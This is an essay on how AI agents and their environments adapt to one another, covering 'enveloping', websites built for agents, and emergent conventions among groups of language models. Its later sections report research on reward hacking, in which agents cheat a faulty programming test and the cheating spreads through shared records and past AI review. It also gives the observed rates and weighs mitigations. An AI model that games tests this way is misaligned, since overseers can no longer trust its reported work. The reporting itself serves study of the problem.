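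This is the clearest case of an artificial agent learning to make people's behaviour predictable because predictability is part of its reward. But the simulated workers always responded to prices as their programmers specified. Real workers might complain, ignore the prices or bring in a battery, and deadlines might prevent them from moving their work to another time. Arnold and colleagues developed the controller for a planned experiment in a real office, which could test how far people cooperate with it.

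### Fitting the world to the machine

People also make the world predictable for machines without any machine steering them. The philosopher Luciano Floridi calls this "enveloping". In industrial robotics, an envelope is the space within which a robot can work successfully. In *The Fourth Revolution* (2014), he gives the example of a dishwasher. Engineers built a box around a simple mechanism, which people learned to load, rather than a robot that could wash dishes at a sink as a person does.

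In many of Amazon's warehouses, robots carry shelves across floors marked with codes, in areas fenced off from people. Los Angeles did something similar for cars in 1925, when new traffic rules restricted where pedestrians could cross the street.

Companies are now doing the same to websites. In January 2026, Google announced a shared protocol that lets AI agents find and pay for products at different shops. In February, the internet company Cloudflare gave websites the option to send agents a plain-text version of a page, without the layout that people see. Moltbook, a social network that opened in January, went further by making AI agents its intended users.

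Enveloping makes machines more reliable, but the machines don't need a drive for predictability, because shop owners do the work in order to sell more. It can also help people. For example, a clearly labelled page is easier for a blind customer to use with a screen reader.

Floridi worries about who ends up adapting. He imagines a couple in which one partner is inflexible and the other adaptable. The inflexible partner does more and more of the housework, and the adaptable one becomes increasingly dependent. The relationship comes to fit the inflexible partner, just as the custom on the narrow path came to fit the walker who never changed sides.

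How much someone loses by refusing to adapt to AI agents depends on how many others have already adapted. Suppose a shop makes a profit of $20,000 a year, and keeping its catalogue readable for agents costs $500. If 1% of its profit depends on customers whose agents skip unreadable shops, the shop loses $200 by refusing, which is less than the cost of adapting. At 10%, it loses $2,000, so adapting is cheaper. Each shop that adapts makes agents more useful, so more customers use them and the remaining shops lose more by refusing.

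Customers may have less choice than the shop. If the shop closes its telephone line because most orders now come from agents, customers who have never used an agent lose a way to buy. Keeping the line open would protect them, but the shop would have to pay for two systems. Monitoring would also have to include people who have stopped coming, and sales records don't show why they left.

Recommender systems leave people more room to respond, but responding takes effort. Someone may skip a post that interests them because one click would bring a week of similar posts. People can train an algorithm this way if they understand roughly how it works and are willing to give up something they want now.

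### Letters and faulty tests

When an AI agent's surroundings are other AI agents, they can all adapt to one another. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024), 24 copies of a language model played a naming game in random pairs. Each agent chose one of ten letters and could see the results of its last five games. Agents gained 100 points if their letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Nobody told them they belonged to a larger group. With three of the four models tested, the whole group had settled on one letter by about the fifteenth round.

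The group could also develop a bias that no agent showed alone. When the only choices were Q and M, one model picked M 50.8% of the time in its first game, which is consistent with no preference. By the third game, the agents' different experiences had raised the figure to about 56%, and the preference kept growing.

Flint Ashery and colleagues then added agents that always used the other letter. The minimum share of these agents needed to overturn an established convention ranged from 2% to 67% of the group, depending on the model and the letter. In one model, a group that started on the weaker letter switched without any such agents.

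Barrie and Törnberg (2025) objected in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage* that the models may have recognised a well-known game from their training data and reproduced its usual result. Flint Ashery and colleagues accepted in their *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) that training data can shape such experiments, but maintained that groups of models can still produce dynamics of their own. The collective bias is the better evidence for this, because a textbook account of the game would not favour M over Q.

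Either way, the experiment shows that a shared norm formed, but not that the agents were minimising surprise. An agent that chose its ten letters at random would lose 35 points a game on average, while one following a shared convention would earn 100, so the points are enough to explain the result. To separate the two explanations, researchers could award the same points whether or not the letters matched. Agents that valued predictable partners for their own sake should still converge on a convention.

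Norms also appear outside the laboratory. *MoltNet* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) followed 148,000 agents on Moltbook for a month. The agents responded strongly to social rewards, converged on the norms of particular communities and enforced them on others. This too has several possible explanations, including that the agents tend to imitate the text they read.

Agents can spread a norm that their instructions forbid. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems in which one test was faulty, so they could pass it only by cheating. Of the agents working alone, 7% cheated. Others worked in teams with a shared record of earlier submissions. When the record showed a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94% of the agents who saw it cheated, compared with 4% when the record contained only honest work. The mark seems to have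 acted like a deontic cue. One model, Claude Opus 5.5, reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat.

Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the work of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round, and nothing marked its work as accepted. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

These agents changed one another's surroundings, because each new cheat became part of what the others saw. But cheating also got code past the test, and a teammate's cheat showed how to do it. When agents saw six teammates submit honest code and fail, 14% cheated, whereas none did when the record was empty. This counts against the idea that agents were trying to keep their surroundings uniform, because an agent that wanted the next entry to resemble the others would have submitted honest code too.

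Monitoring the agents' work did not stop cheating from spreading. An AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents who then saw a cheat in the record, nearly always marked as rejected, cheated themselves. Deleting rejected work might help, but the team would lose its record of what had failed. Warnings from honest agents were more effective. In teams with one cheater, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 did after one warning, and 2 after a second. But the warning had to come early, because once the cheat was marked as accepted in the record, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning. Warnings also depend on some agent noticing the fault, and a mistaken warning could lead others to abandon sound work.

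Another option is to replace the agents between tasks. After seeing an accepted cheat on one problem, 70% of agents cheated on a new problem in the same conversation, even though the new record was empty. Among agents whose first record had been empty, 32% cheated on the new problem. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's written notes, 39% cheated. Replacing the agent removes most of the effect, but it also discards anything useful the first agent had learned and not written down.
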